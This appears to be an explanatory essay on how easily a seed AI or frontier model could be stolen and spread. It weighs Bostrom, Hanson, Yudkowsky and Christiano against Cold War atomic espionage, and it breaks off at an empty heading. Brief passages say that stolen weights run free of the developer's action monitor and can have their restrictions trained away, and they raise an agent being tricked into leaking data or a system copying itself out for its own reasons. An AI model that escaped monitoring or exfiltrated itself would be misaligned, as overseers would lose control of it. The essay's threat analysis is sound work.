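# Theft and diffusion of seed AI software: how easily a powerful AI system could be copied, and who could acquire it

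## What a seed AI is and what a thief would have to copy

A seed AI is an AI system able to improve its own design, so that it could grow into a far more capable one. No developer claims to have built one. Writers on AI risk care about seed AI because a project that owned one might get far ahead of every rival within months, and would then hold a great deal of power. But because a seed AI would be software, someone who gained access to the machines it ran on could send a copy over a network or carry it out on a drive. The owner would still have the original and might not notice the theft. How hard the theft would be, who could manage it and what they could do with the copy all depend on what the software consists of, and the answer has changed a good deal since the question first came up.

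### From the intelligence explosion to the seed AI

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the underlying argument in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The machines it designed would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

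The term "seed AI" came later. *Seed AI*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, credits it to the forum's founder, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The entry defines a seed AI narrowly, as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. It would probably start with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds of rewriting.

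The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and used it more loosely. His seed AI improves its own architecture, unlike the "child machine" that Alan Turing imagined in 1950, a program with a more or less fixed design that learns its content as a child does. In its early stages, Bostrom's system would rely on trial and error and on help from its programmers. Later it would understand its own workings well enough to devise new algorithms, and each version could then design a smarter successor, a process Bostrom calls recursive self-improvement.

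### Takeoff, crossover and the size of the lead

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, gives Bostrom's three speeds: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, minutes to days for a fast one. His model of the process is a single ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

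Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The effort comes from the system itself, from the project's staff and from the rest of the world. At the crossover point the system's own share overtakes the other two:

$$O_{\text{system}} > O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

Bostrom worked through an example in which outside effort stays constant at *c* and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's capability *I*. Before crossover, capability grows at the rate *cI*, and he chose *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, the rate becomes *(c + I)I*. From the point where the system's effort equals the outside effort, capability doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. He offered these curves as illustrations,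 not forecasts.

It is much less clear whether any project could reach crossover. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. If the company made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and Google's next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is far too weak to produce runaway improvement. The post finds Bostrom's case for a fairly quick takeoff unconvincing.

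Before the crossover point, most of the system's improvement comes from the project's staff and the wider research world, which a thief cannot copy. A copy stolen after that point would contain most of what it needs to keep improving, provided the thief could give it enough computers.

If the frontrunner (the project that leads in capability) gained a large enough lead to dominate the world, it would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. It might use that advantage to set up a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. That agency could be a democracy, a tyranny, one dominant AI, or a body of global norms with real enforcement.

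A fairly ordinary lead could be enough for the frontrunner to finish well ahead. In another of Bostrom's examples, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The frontrunner starts six months before its nearest follower, so it finishes three months before the follower reaches crossover. But if the follower stole the frontrunner's system in month nine, both would, in principle, have a system at crossover on the same day.

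*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), the reading group's post on the next chapter, presents the AI researcher Paul Christiano's doubts that a single project could get so far ahead. He argues that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely. KatjaGrace adds that AI could surpass the rest of humanity's joint efforts without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies.

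Diffusion is part of the dispute because, as Bostrom writes on page 79, the gap between the frontrunner and its followers depends partly on how fast the source of the lead spreads. He sees reasons to expect that imitation would hold a leader back, but also reasons why a follower too far behind could not use what it copied.

### The parts of a present-day system

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) treats openness about source code, scientific ideas and data separately, because each has different strategic consequences. The list of what a thief might take needs to be a little longer. The sizes given below are order-of-magnitude estimates based on public information about other models, since developers rarely publish the sizes of their leading systems.

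Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. They are stored as ordinary files, which for a very large model total between a few hundred gigabytes and a few terabytes, small enough to fit on a portable drive. A thief who copies only the weights gets the product of the owner's most expensive work, but still needs specialised processors and a program to run the model. Free programs exist for common designs, and a skilled team could probably write one for an unusual design. The thief could then use the model, train away restrictions that the developer had trained in, and run as many copies as their hardware allowed. The weights do not include the method that produced them, so the copy's abilities would stay roughly as they were when it was stolen unless the thief had the people and machines to develop it further.

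Source code is text, and even a large codebase seldom exceeds a few gigabytes. The part that defines a model's architecture can be a few hundred lines. A thief with the training code would still have to pay for the computing power to run it, which for a leading model means a large number of processors for weeks or months. Serving code, which runs the finished model for users, is less useful to a thief who has no model, but a rival company could use it to cut the cost of running its own models.

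Algorithmic insights are ideas and methods that let a developer train better models with the same computing power. They exist in researchers' heads and in traces scattered across code, internal documents and chat messages, and a valuable one may fit in a paragraph. Better algorithms, along with cheaper hardware, cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021. Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as an important way ideas spread, so a company can lose this part of its lead even if no one breaches its computers. An insight is of little use to a small group with no data centre, but it may be worth more than the weights to a follower that already trains large models, since it can improve every model the follower trains afterwards.

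Training data is probably the bulkiest component, at tens of terabytes for text alone and far more with images and video. Much of the raw text comes from the public web, so a competitor would instead want the filtering, the material that experts wrote to order, and the automatically scored tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The data would save a thief time and money, but someone would still have to train a model on it.

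The tools around the model are programs that let it run commands, look things up, keep notes and hand parts of a job to other copies of itself. They are much smaller than the weights. A thief could attach them to another model, such as an open-weight one (whose weights anyone may download), though they would be less useful to a weaker model. Some of the tools restrict what the model can do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Such a monitor is separate from the weights, so someone who stole only the weights would run the model without it. That would suit a thief who wants no restrictions, but it would put everyone at greater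 risk if the model behaved dangerously.

These distinctions make the older definition of a seed AI, a program that rewrites its own source code, harder to apply. That definition suits a system whose ability lies in its code. A present-day model's code reveals little about what the model can do, and a lasting improvement usually takes another training run, after many experiments to find out what is worth training. The weights might therefore satisfy a thief who wants a capable assistant, but a thief who wants a takeoff of their own would also want the training code and the insights, or people able to reinvent them, together with computing power on the scale of a large laboratory. Stealing software does not supply the computers, and Bostrom makes a similar point about software that developers give away, which helps people who have the hardware and the skill to use it.

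### The compact program that Bostrom had in mind

In 2014 it was reasonable to imagine something much smaller. On page 83 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that, depending on the design, the AI route might take a very large research programme or be open to a small group, and he does not rule out a lone hacker. A system with many parts that must be tuned to each other and then painstakingly filled with custom-made content would need a big project. If building a seed AI required only getting a few basic principles right, a small team or one individual might manage it, especially if most of the earlier progress was already in the open literature. He also supposes that AI research needs only a personal computer.

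He did not describe the theft of such a program, but one person could carry it on any storage device. The design, the method and the means of further improvement would all be in the same short text, so the thief would not have to work out which part to steal. If a personal computer was enough to develop the program, the thief could presumably start it on one too.

Today's large models combine features of both of Bostrom's cases. Their basic design is fairly simple and largely public, as in the compact case. Their content is enormous, as in the other case, but it is learned from data, using a great deal of computing power, rather than entered by hand. The main consequence for theft is that making a model costs far more than copying it. A group able to steal Bostrom's compact program might have had some chance of writing it, but hardly any of the people who could store a copy of a leading model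 today could have trained one. Theft has therefore become attractive to many who have no other way to get such a model. A compact seed AI remains possible in principle, since someone may yet find a way to train comparable systems with far less computing power, but the leading laboratories are not building their systems that way.

### How close current systems come

AI laboratories' systems already do part of the work of building their successors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June 2026 the company found human code review had become its bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If machines did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole process would be five times faster. Writing 80% of the code is also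 not the same as doing 80% of the work, since building an AI system involves more than writing code.

In September Anthropic published a broader measure, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the measured areas had reached AL5.

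Six months is a short time for such a rise, but the figure calls for some caution. Anthropic compiled it from its own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveats that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement has not arrived, but Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* notes that the company did not specify how close its systems are.

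The index also can't be used to measure the distance to crossover. Bostrom's condition compares the system's contribution with everything that people contribute, inside and outside the project, including the chips and published research of others. The index classifies tasks inside one company by who does most of the work, and a task at AL4 still has a human supervisor, whose judgement may account for much of its value. By these figures, someone who had stolen Claude's weights in August 2026 would have needed their own research staff to set the goals and check the results.

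## Arguments that software is easier to steal than physical assets, and arguments against

Stealing an AI system might be easier than developing it further, which would require the thief to have their own staff and computers. In 2014 Larks, a participant in KatjaGrace's reading group on *Superintelligence*, compared an international AI project with a shared nuclear one. A country that left the nuclear project to continue alone would have to build reactors and obtain fissile uranium or plutonium, while one that left the AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives.

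Larks did not argue the point further. The claim is plausible for the compact program Bostrom had in mind in 2014. For today's systems, several parts of it hold up fairly well, but one mostly fails.

### Taking a copy

Software theft is harder to notice than the theft of a warhead, because copying a file leaves the original in place, while a stolen warhead will be missing at the next count. An owner who doesn't know about the theft will not change its plans or warn its government, and the thief can come back for the next version. But whether the owner notices depends largely on how well it monitors its machines. Moving terabytes out of a data centre takes time and can leave records of who opened the files and where the data went, provided someone keeps and reads them. A researcher who takes an idea to a new job leaves no record at all. Some physical thefts are also hard to detect. An enrichment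 plant processes uranium in bulk, and its operators can measure the quantities only to within some error, so an insider who diverted small amounts might hide the loss inside that error.

Copying software also costs very little. Bostrom describes software and knowledge of algorithms as non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A thief with one copy of a model can make a thousand, hide them in different countries and sell some of them, whereas a second warhead is as hard to get as the first. The copies cost little to store, but a copy does nothing until it runs on a computer, and running more copies at once takes more processors.

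Software differs most from nuclear weapons in how easily a thief can move it. A warhead is heavy, radioactive and guarded by soldiers. Nobody could carry off an enrichment plant, so a state that wanted one would have to steal the designs, which a spy can copy as easily as any other document, and then build it. Model weights are more useful to a thief than a centrifuge design because they are the finished product. An attacker can also try to steal them over a network from another country, with little risk of arrest, and try again after a failure. The attacker still needs a way to get the weights out, however. A developer could disconnect the machines that hold its weights from outside networks and search everyone who leaves the building. But a company that sells access to its model over the internet has to keep the weights on machines that handle outside requests, so it can't isolate them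 completely.

The weakest claim is that a software thief needs no rare material. Large present-day models depend on specialised processors that only a few companies can make, though the claim would hold for a program that ran on a personal computer. Writing for OpenAI in *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that more than five million such processors are devoted to AI in the United States. They leave open whether computing power will become a decisive resource for nations, and how much of it is needed to reach the most important levels of capability.

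Processors are still easier to get than fissile material. Companies sell them and rent them out by the hour, and a rival developer already owns a lot of them. The need for processors would probably stop an amateur from starting their own takeoff, but would hardly slow a state or company that already trains large models.

Finally, the owner cannot undo the theft. Recovering a stolen warhead deprives the thief of it, but police who recover a stolen drive can't rule out another copy. Encryption helps if the thief fails to get the key, although anyone who runs the model has to decrypt it somewhere. A stolen model may still lose its value if the frontrunner trains a much better one. A stolen seed AI could keep its value, because it could go on improving in the thief's hands. The owner's government might then try to cut off the thief's supply of processors or destroy the data centre.

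### Making use of it

Bostrom agrees that imitation slows a leader down, but on page 79 of *Superintelligence* he warns that it may not always help those behind. He compares the follower to a racing cyclist who has fallen too far behind the other riders for them to shelter him from the wind. A project that far behind might not understand the frontrunner's advances well enough to use them. The frontrunner might also have moved to a more advanced technology platform, so its later innovations would not work on the follower's older one. With a big enough lead, the frontrunner could stop leaks from its research programme or sabotage its rivals.

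This argument is stronger for ideas than for a finished system. A follower who couldn't understand the frontrunner's research might still be able to run its model, just as people use phones they couldn't build. If the stolen system were good at programming, it could also help the thief by explaining its own code and adapting it to different processors, which a stolen centrifuge couldn't do. But the thief would first have to get the system running, and would have to trust its advice.

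Organisations can also be slow to use technology that works. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's impact on the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it, and less on the technology. A government with a stolen system would face the same difficulty, though Danzig was not talking about theft.

Bostrom adds on page 82 that when two projects take different approaches, the one with the worse approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch its rival closely. Larks objected in the reading group that anyone with access to the rival's code could just run it. The rival could disguise the code or guard its machines better, but anyone able to spy that closely would probably be a government, which could afford a team to figure out how the code worked.

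DanielFilan, another participant, replied several years later with two reasons for delay: a project might take a while to accept that its own technology would not overtake the rival's, and the stolen code might be written for different computing resources. Both are reasonable, but neither would delay a determined government indefinitely. A third participant, pcm, pointed out that page 82 doesn't mention access to code. Larks accepted this and suggested that Bostrom might have meant something less than access to the rival's codebase.

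Distinguishing theft of the method from theft of the trained model settles most of the disagreement. A spy who learns only a rival's method has to train a new model with it, which could well take months. Setting up a stolen copy of the weights and the program that runs them takes much less time, if suitable processors are available.

Bostrom also expects slower diffusion if the frontrunner is itself an AI system, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. Organisations run by people have trouble keeping trade secrets partly because employees have interests of their own, but an AI system's parts need not have separate preferences. The Manhattan Project, by comparison, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, although most were construction workers or building operators.

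Bostrom's argument doesn't yet apply to the leading laboratories, where people still direct the work. A partly automated laboratory might have fewer employees for a spy to approach, but each might have access to more of the system. The argument also assumes that the AI's parts would be perfectly loyal. But an outsider might trick an AI agent into handing over data, or the system might send out a copy of itself for its own reasons.

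### Christiano's case for ordinary diffusion

In his guest section for KatjaGrace's post, Paul Christiano puts less weight on theft, because he expects the technology to spread anyway. He argues that unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size, a small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, and larger groups will overtake it. Usually the small group has sold or leased its technology before then, since a technology is worth more when more people use it. In a war it might withhold the technology for fear of strengthening an enemy, but Christiano expects coalitions to form and share technology until at most a handful of competing factions remain.

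World output in 2014 was about $80 trillion. With the 10,000-fold jump in productivity that Christiano described, a project with a billion-dollar budget would produce the equivalent of $10 trillion, about an eighth of the total. In the comments, he called this a modest fraction and added that a 1,000-fold jump would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. A project that spent $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold jump to reach the same $10 trillion. Leading developers now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so this part of his case is weaker than it was in 2014.

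The commenter diegocaleiro thought the requirement too strict, because a project could gain a decisive advantage by controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or by stealing wealth faster than the world created it. Christiano replied that a firm that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to get away with taking everyone else's. Bostrom similarly thinks a powerful state might try to acquire a foreign project through theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or conquest, and might destroy one it could not acquire.

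Christiano concedes that if AI research suddenly became far more important than other resources, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He considers this fairly unlikely, and the change would have to surprise most of the world.

If Christiano is right about diffusion, a large follower gains less from theft than it might seem, because it would soon have bought or reinvented much of the technology anyway. A small thief would be in an even worse position, with the frontrunner's technology but not the frontrunner's budget. The rest of the world would overtake the thief for the same reasons it overtakes small inventors.

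### The Hanson-Yudkowsky exchange

An earlier dispute was about whether AI projects would share their improvements at all. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, a collection of blog posts mostly from late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over how quickly AI systems would be able to improve themselves. Hanson expected many developers to advance together, while Yudkowsky thought a single system could pull away from all the others.

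Much depends on how strongly a system's improvements speed up its next improvements. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky explains what a strong loop is using the chip maker Intel. If giving Intel much more or much less computing power would tremendously speed up or slow down its progress, then the computers it produces would be driving that progress. If the effect would be small, something else would have to explain its progress. A system with a strong enough loop would have little need to trade with anyone.

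Yudkowsky also thought that AI systems would have difficulty trading what they had learned. Two systems that had each learned what an apple is would have formed their concepts independently, so their thoughts would in effect be written in different languages. AI developers at the time had no standard stock of learned content to buy and plug into a new program, and they found it easier to repeat the learning from example data.

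In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson answered that new technologies nearly always start out in many incompatible styles and then converge. Some early cars, for example, ran on steam. Once standards settle, those who stick with unusual designs tend to lose out. He wrote that academic researchers neglect compatibility because they care more about publishing papers than about building real systems, whereas commercial developers have good reasons to share. He thought information leaks and common standards would reduce the inequality between projects even if nobody set out to cooperate.

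Hanson eventually traced the disagreement to the difference between a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, and its content, the many small parts that developers can add or swap. If AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share most of it, no project is likely to get far ahead of the rest. For one to do so, it would need a series of powerful architectural insights. He imagined twenty, each doubling the system's effectiveness:

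$$2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

He thought even a millionfold gain would be nowhere near enough for Yudkowsky's scenario, and he saw no evidence for such a dense run of insights. His experience partly explains this scepticism. KatjaGrace quotes him as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with another.

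Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had left out a weak point: it is much easier to argue that AI systems will keep pace with each other than to argue that they won't, as a group, leave humans behind.

Neither man's picture fits the present very well. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Pruet and colleagues conclude from recent history, among other lessons, that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, will solve any challenge in which success can be measured, given enough data and computing power. That is a bold generalisation, but it fits events since 2008 much better than Hanson's dismissal does. Hanson did better on convergence, since large models now share a similar and largely public basic design. But leading laboratories keep most of their best weights private, so common standards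 have not led to the open trade he hoped for.

Yudkowsky's barrier would do little to stop a thief. It applies to moving knowledge between systems with different designs, but a thief who takes the whole system gets the architecture and the content together and has nothing to translate. Yudkowsky's belief in the importance of large insights also makes theft look more rewarding, because a few stolen ideas could be worth a great deal. In Hanson's arithmetic, a spy who stole ten of the twenty insights would make their own system about 1,000 times as effective, although the frontrunner would still be 1,000 times ahead. If progress comes from content instead, a spy would have to keep collecting small improvements for years or copy the finished model.

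### Shared code and the size of a lead

Publication, like theft, gives other people access to software, so Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness gives some idea of what theft might do to a developer's lead. If all developers had the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them could run AI close to the best available, and the last stages of the race would be tighter.

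Even so, copying a published idea and putting it to work takes time and effort, so its originator may have a temporary monopoly without secrecy or legal protection. Firms do some of their own research partly to build the skill to keep up with the field, which economists call absorptive capacity. The need for this skill favours thieves who are already AI developers.

Sharing also changes the odds between large and small groups. If every developer must make all the discoveries alone, Bostrom expects a group's chance of winning to rise faster than its size. If everyone works from the same stock of ideas and the winner adds one last insight, the chance rises roughly in proportion to size. For a group of size *n*:

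$$P_{\text{closed}} \propto n^{k} \quad (k > 1), \qquad P_{\text{open}} \propto n$$

Bostrom gives no value for *k*. If it were 2, a group ten times as large as its rival would have 100 times the rival's chance in the closed race but only ten times in the open one. A small group that stole the frontrunner's ideas would considerably improve its odds, as long as it had enough computing power and only the last insight was missing. If computing power were the bottleneck, the advantage would go to whoever could pay for it. Bostrom notes that computing power is fairly widely distributed, easy to exchange for money, and somewhat open to government control.

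A narrower lead would also give the frontrunner less time to be careful. Bostrom imagines a developer whose AI is complete except for a control mechanism that needs another six months of work. In a tight race, a developer that took those six months might lose the lead to someone less cautious. A frontrunner that only suspected a theft could face the same pressure. Having several AI systems would not necessarily make the world safer either, because copies of one design may share a flaw in how their owners control them.

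Theft is only partly comparable to openness. A developer that publishes its work helps everyone and can keep publishing updates, but a thief usually gets a single version and has strong reasons to keep it secret. Theft would bring the thief closer to the frontrunner without helping anyone else, so the likely result is a race between two projects rather than among the dozen that openness might have produced.

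### When theft would close the gap

For theft to wipe out a lead, the thief would need a system that runs without the frontrunner's staff or special equipment, along with comparable computing power. They would also have to get it running quickly. Suppose the frontrunner's capability doubles every *T* months and the thief needs *d* months to start the copy, which doesn't improve in the meantime. When the copy starts, the frontrunner is ahead by a factor of

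$$2^{d/T}$$

If capability doubles every 18 months, a three-month delay leaves the frontrunner only about 12% ahead of a rival. If it doubles every month, the same delay leaves the frontrunner eight times as capable. The months that Bostrom says switching would take would therefore matter little in a slow takeoff, but could decide the outcome of a fast one. A thief hoping to exploit a fast takeoff would need a suitable data centre ready before the theft, and would probably have to steal the system after crossover, when it could do most of the work of improving itself.

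Christiano's view is most convincing for a slow takeoff. A thief would then have plenty of time to get the system working, but so would competitors who buy the technology, hire the people who built it or make the same discoveries themselves. Theft brings the largest gains when progress is too fast for ordinary diffusion to keep up but slow enough for the thief to get the copy running in time. Bostrom says strategically important technologies have typically spread with lags of a few months to a few years. A takeoff that lasted about a year would give a well-prepared thief enough time, but leave little for anyone who waited for the technology to spread without theft.

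## What espionage did for earlier technology races

Bostrom bases his estimate that important technologies spread within a few months to a few years partly on six technologies that the superpowers competed over during the Cold War. For each one, Box 5 of *Superintelligence* gives roughly how long it took a second country to get it after the first.

| Technology | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
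| Hydrogen bomb | 36 |
| Launching a satellite | 4 |
| Launching a person into space | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

Bostrom notes that these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. He adds that spies and public information often helped the country that was behind, and that seeing someone else succeed encourages a follower to try.

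Six cases are too few for an average to mean much. The median gap is 20 months, but no race in the table had a gap between 4 and 36 months. The three short gaps all come from rocketry, where both countries had been building their own vehicles for years, so they are weak evidence about copying. They are also hardly independent, since the Soviet Union launched its first satellite on a version of its first intercontinental missile.

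The gaps also depend on what counts as having the technology. The 36-month gap fits the two-stage hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in November 1955, but the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, dates the first Soviet thermonuclear test to 1953, less than a year after the American one. The table also can't show how much time espionage saved, because nobody can rerun the races without the spies.

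Bostrom thinks large software projects might be a closer comparison with AI, but the lags between competing projects are hard to measure because developers release software in instalments. He gives an example from mathematics, in which British government cryptographers discovered the main ideas of public-key encryption in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics discovered the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

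### The Soviet atomic bomb

The fission bomb is the best documented of the six races, and the one where spies contributed most visibly. Soviet intelligence knew about Western research on a bomb by September 1941, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. By late September 1944, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, was reading a new batch of about 3,000 pages of intelligence. A physicist who joined the Soviet office for atomic espionage after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*.

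The most useful source was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bombs. In June 1945, a few weeks before the first test, he gave the courier Harry Gold a diagram, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In September he reported how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and described ideas for better bombs. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb reached Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet project, in October. Wartime security caught none of the spies at Los Alamos. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Gold was useful partly because he was so inconspicuous. With him as courier, scientists and Soviet officials, both of whom the authorities were watching, never had to meet.

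The people who received this material could understand it. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001) describes a strong pre-war school of nuclear physics, including a Leningrad institute that built Europe's first cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Soviet physicists had already calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, but the German invasion of 1941 prevented publication of their paper, according to an interview with the historian David Holloway at the Nuclear Museum.

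Estimates of the time saved are fairly close. Holloway believes the secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, said one or two years at most in an interview for Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Soviet scientists had an interest in playing down the spies' contribution, and former intelligence officers had an interest in exaggerating it. But Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, also estimated one to two years in 1950, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. If the saving was between six months and two years, the gap without espionage would have been 55 to 73 months, and theft shortened it by between a ninth and a third.

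That is a modest return on a nearly complete description of the bomb. A working weapon needs both a design and the plutonium to put in it, and a country can work on the two at the same time. In the simplest case, the time to the first test is

$$T = \max(T_{\text{plutonium}},\ T_{\text{design}})$$

Once making the plutonium takes longer than designing the bomb, a better design does not bring the test forward. The Soviet project seems to have been in this position by the end. Its managers had planned on two and a half years, but trouble with the plutonium production reactor delayed the test by 18 months, according to Weapons and Warfare. The project took four years in total.

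Before 1945 the Soviet Union was also short of uranium. The New York Review of Books points out that a graphite reactor like the one Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago would have needed much more than Soviet physicists could get. At the end of the war, Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and Kurchatov later said this saved about a year. Seizing that raw material may have helped about as much as the espionage did.

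The spies also helped with plutonium by supplying information about reactors. Soviet planners knew from the published American success that plutonium would work, so they could concentrate on it without rushing to enrich uranium. The formula is therefore too strict if it implies that documents could save no time once materials were scarce.

The theft also contributed to the United States overestimating its lead. In 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 its analysts doubted that one could arrive before 1953 and were almost certain it would not come before 1951. History Today estimates that without Fuchs, the Soviet test would have come between early 1950 and the summer of 1951, as the 1946 forecast predicted. The theft doesn't explain the whole error, because American analysts also underestimated Soviet industry, but a leader that fails to detect a theft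 will tend to overestimate how much time it has.

### What the documents left out

Even with the plans, Soviet engineers had to redo much of the work. Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb design, asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Most of the trouble was in engineering and manufacture, so the project brought in senior engineers.

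In a 1995 paper reprinted in MacKenzie's book, MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that building a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." The usual example is riding a bicycle.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's first piece of evidence is that the original designers badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers, who said that even computer programs of up to a million lines couldn't replace judgement formed by working with experienced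 colleagues and watching tests.

The British case shows that having some of the original scientists was not enough either. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory when the United States ended the collaboration in 1946. Their government first planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons, and the intended copy had taken five years, longer than the original. It also differed from the original because the British changed the design for safety.

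But MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge two points that are hard to reconcile with the theory. Every country that had tested a bomb by 1995 seems to have succeeded at the first attempt, which is surprising if the essential skills can't be written down. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb also made the step faster than it had. North Korea later broke the run of first-time successes, when its 2006 test fell far short of the yield it had announced. MacKenzie and Spinardi also admit that their chronologies mix the difficulty of designing a bomb with that of producing the material for it, and that some designers may have stressed judgement because they opposed a ban on testing.

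An American experiment in the 1960s is probably the best evidence on the other side. As Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts, the Livermore laboratory hired three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one using only unclassified information. Experts considered their design workable, which suggests that a few capable people can work out much of the necessary physics without help from anyone who has done it before. However, the three never had to build the device, and most of the difficulties MacKenzie and Spinardi describe arose in building.

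In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Aaron Dennis thinks that missing skills make a weapons programme fail more often, cost more and take longer, but rarely stop it. He also points out that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit forever. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory needed a technician with a special touch. Now a laboratory buys a machine and trains people to use it. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this "black boxing", and they accept that it makes weapons easier to develop. But they cite Iraq, which bought a lot of specialised equipment and still had no bomb in 1991, after about 15 years, largely because it lacked skilled people. Israel had also cut off one possible source of plutonium by destroying an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

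### Khan's centrifuges

The Soviet Union kept the plans its spies obtained, but a thief may also become a supplier, as the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan did. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan used these to build an enrichment plant, and from the 1980s Khan's network sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

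Iran, North Korea and Libya all obtained stolen centrifuge plans easily enough, but what they achieved with them depended on their engineers, their industry and the diplomatic pressure on them. Iran acquired drawings and parts in 1987 but began enriching uranium at its Natanz plant only in 2006, after technical trouble and a suspension it had negotiated with European governments. North Korea showed American visitors a working centrifuge plant in 2010. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without having enriched any significant amount. According to Dennis, Khan had promised the Libyans a complete production system, but it is unclear who in Libya could have operated it, and the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill it lacked.

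Pakistan had a similar experience. US officials said that China had given it the design of a warhead that had already worked in a Chinese test, but Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it. Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs, which would have removed the shortage of material for a first weapon. If those reports are right, the remaining delay came mainly from learning to build the bomb.

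### Why stolen weapon designs help less than they used to

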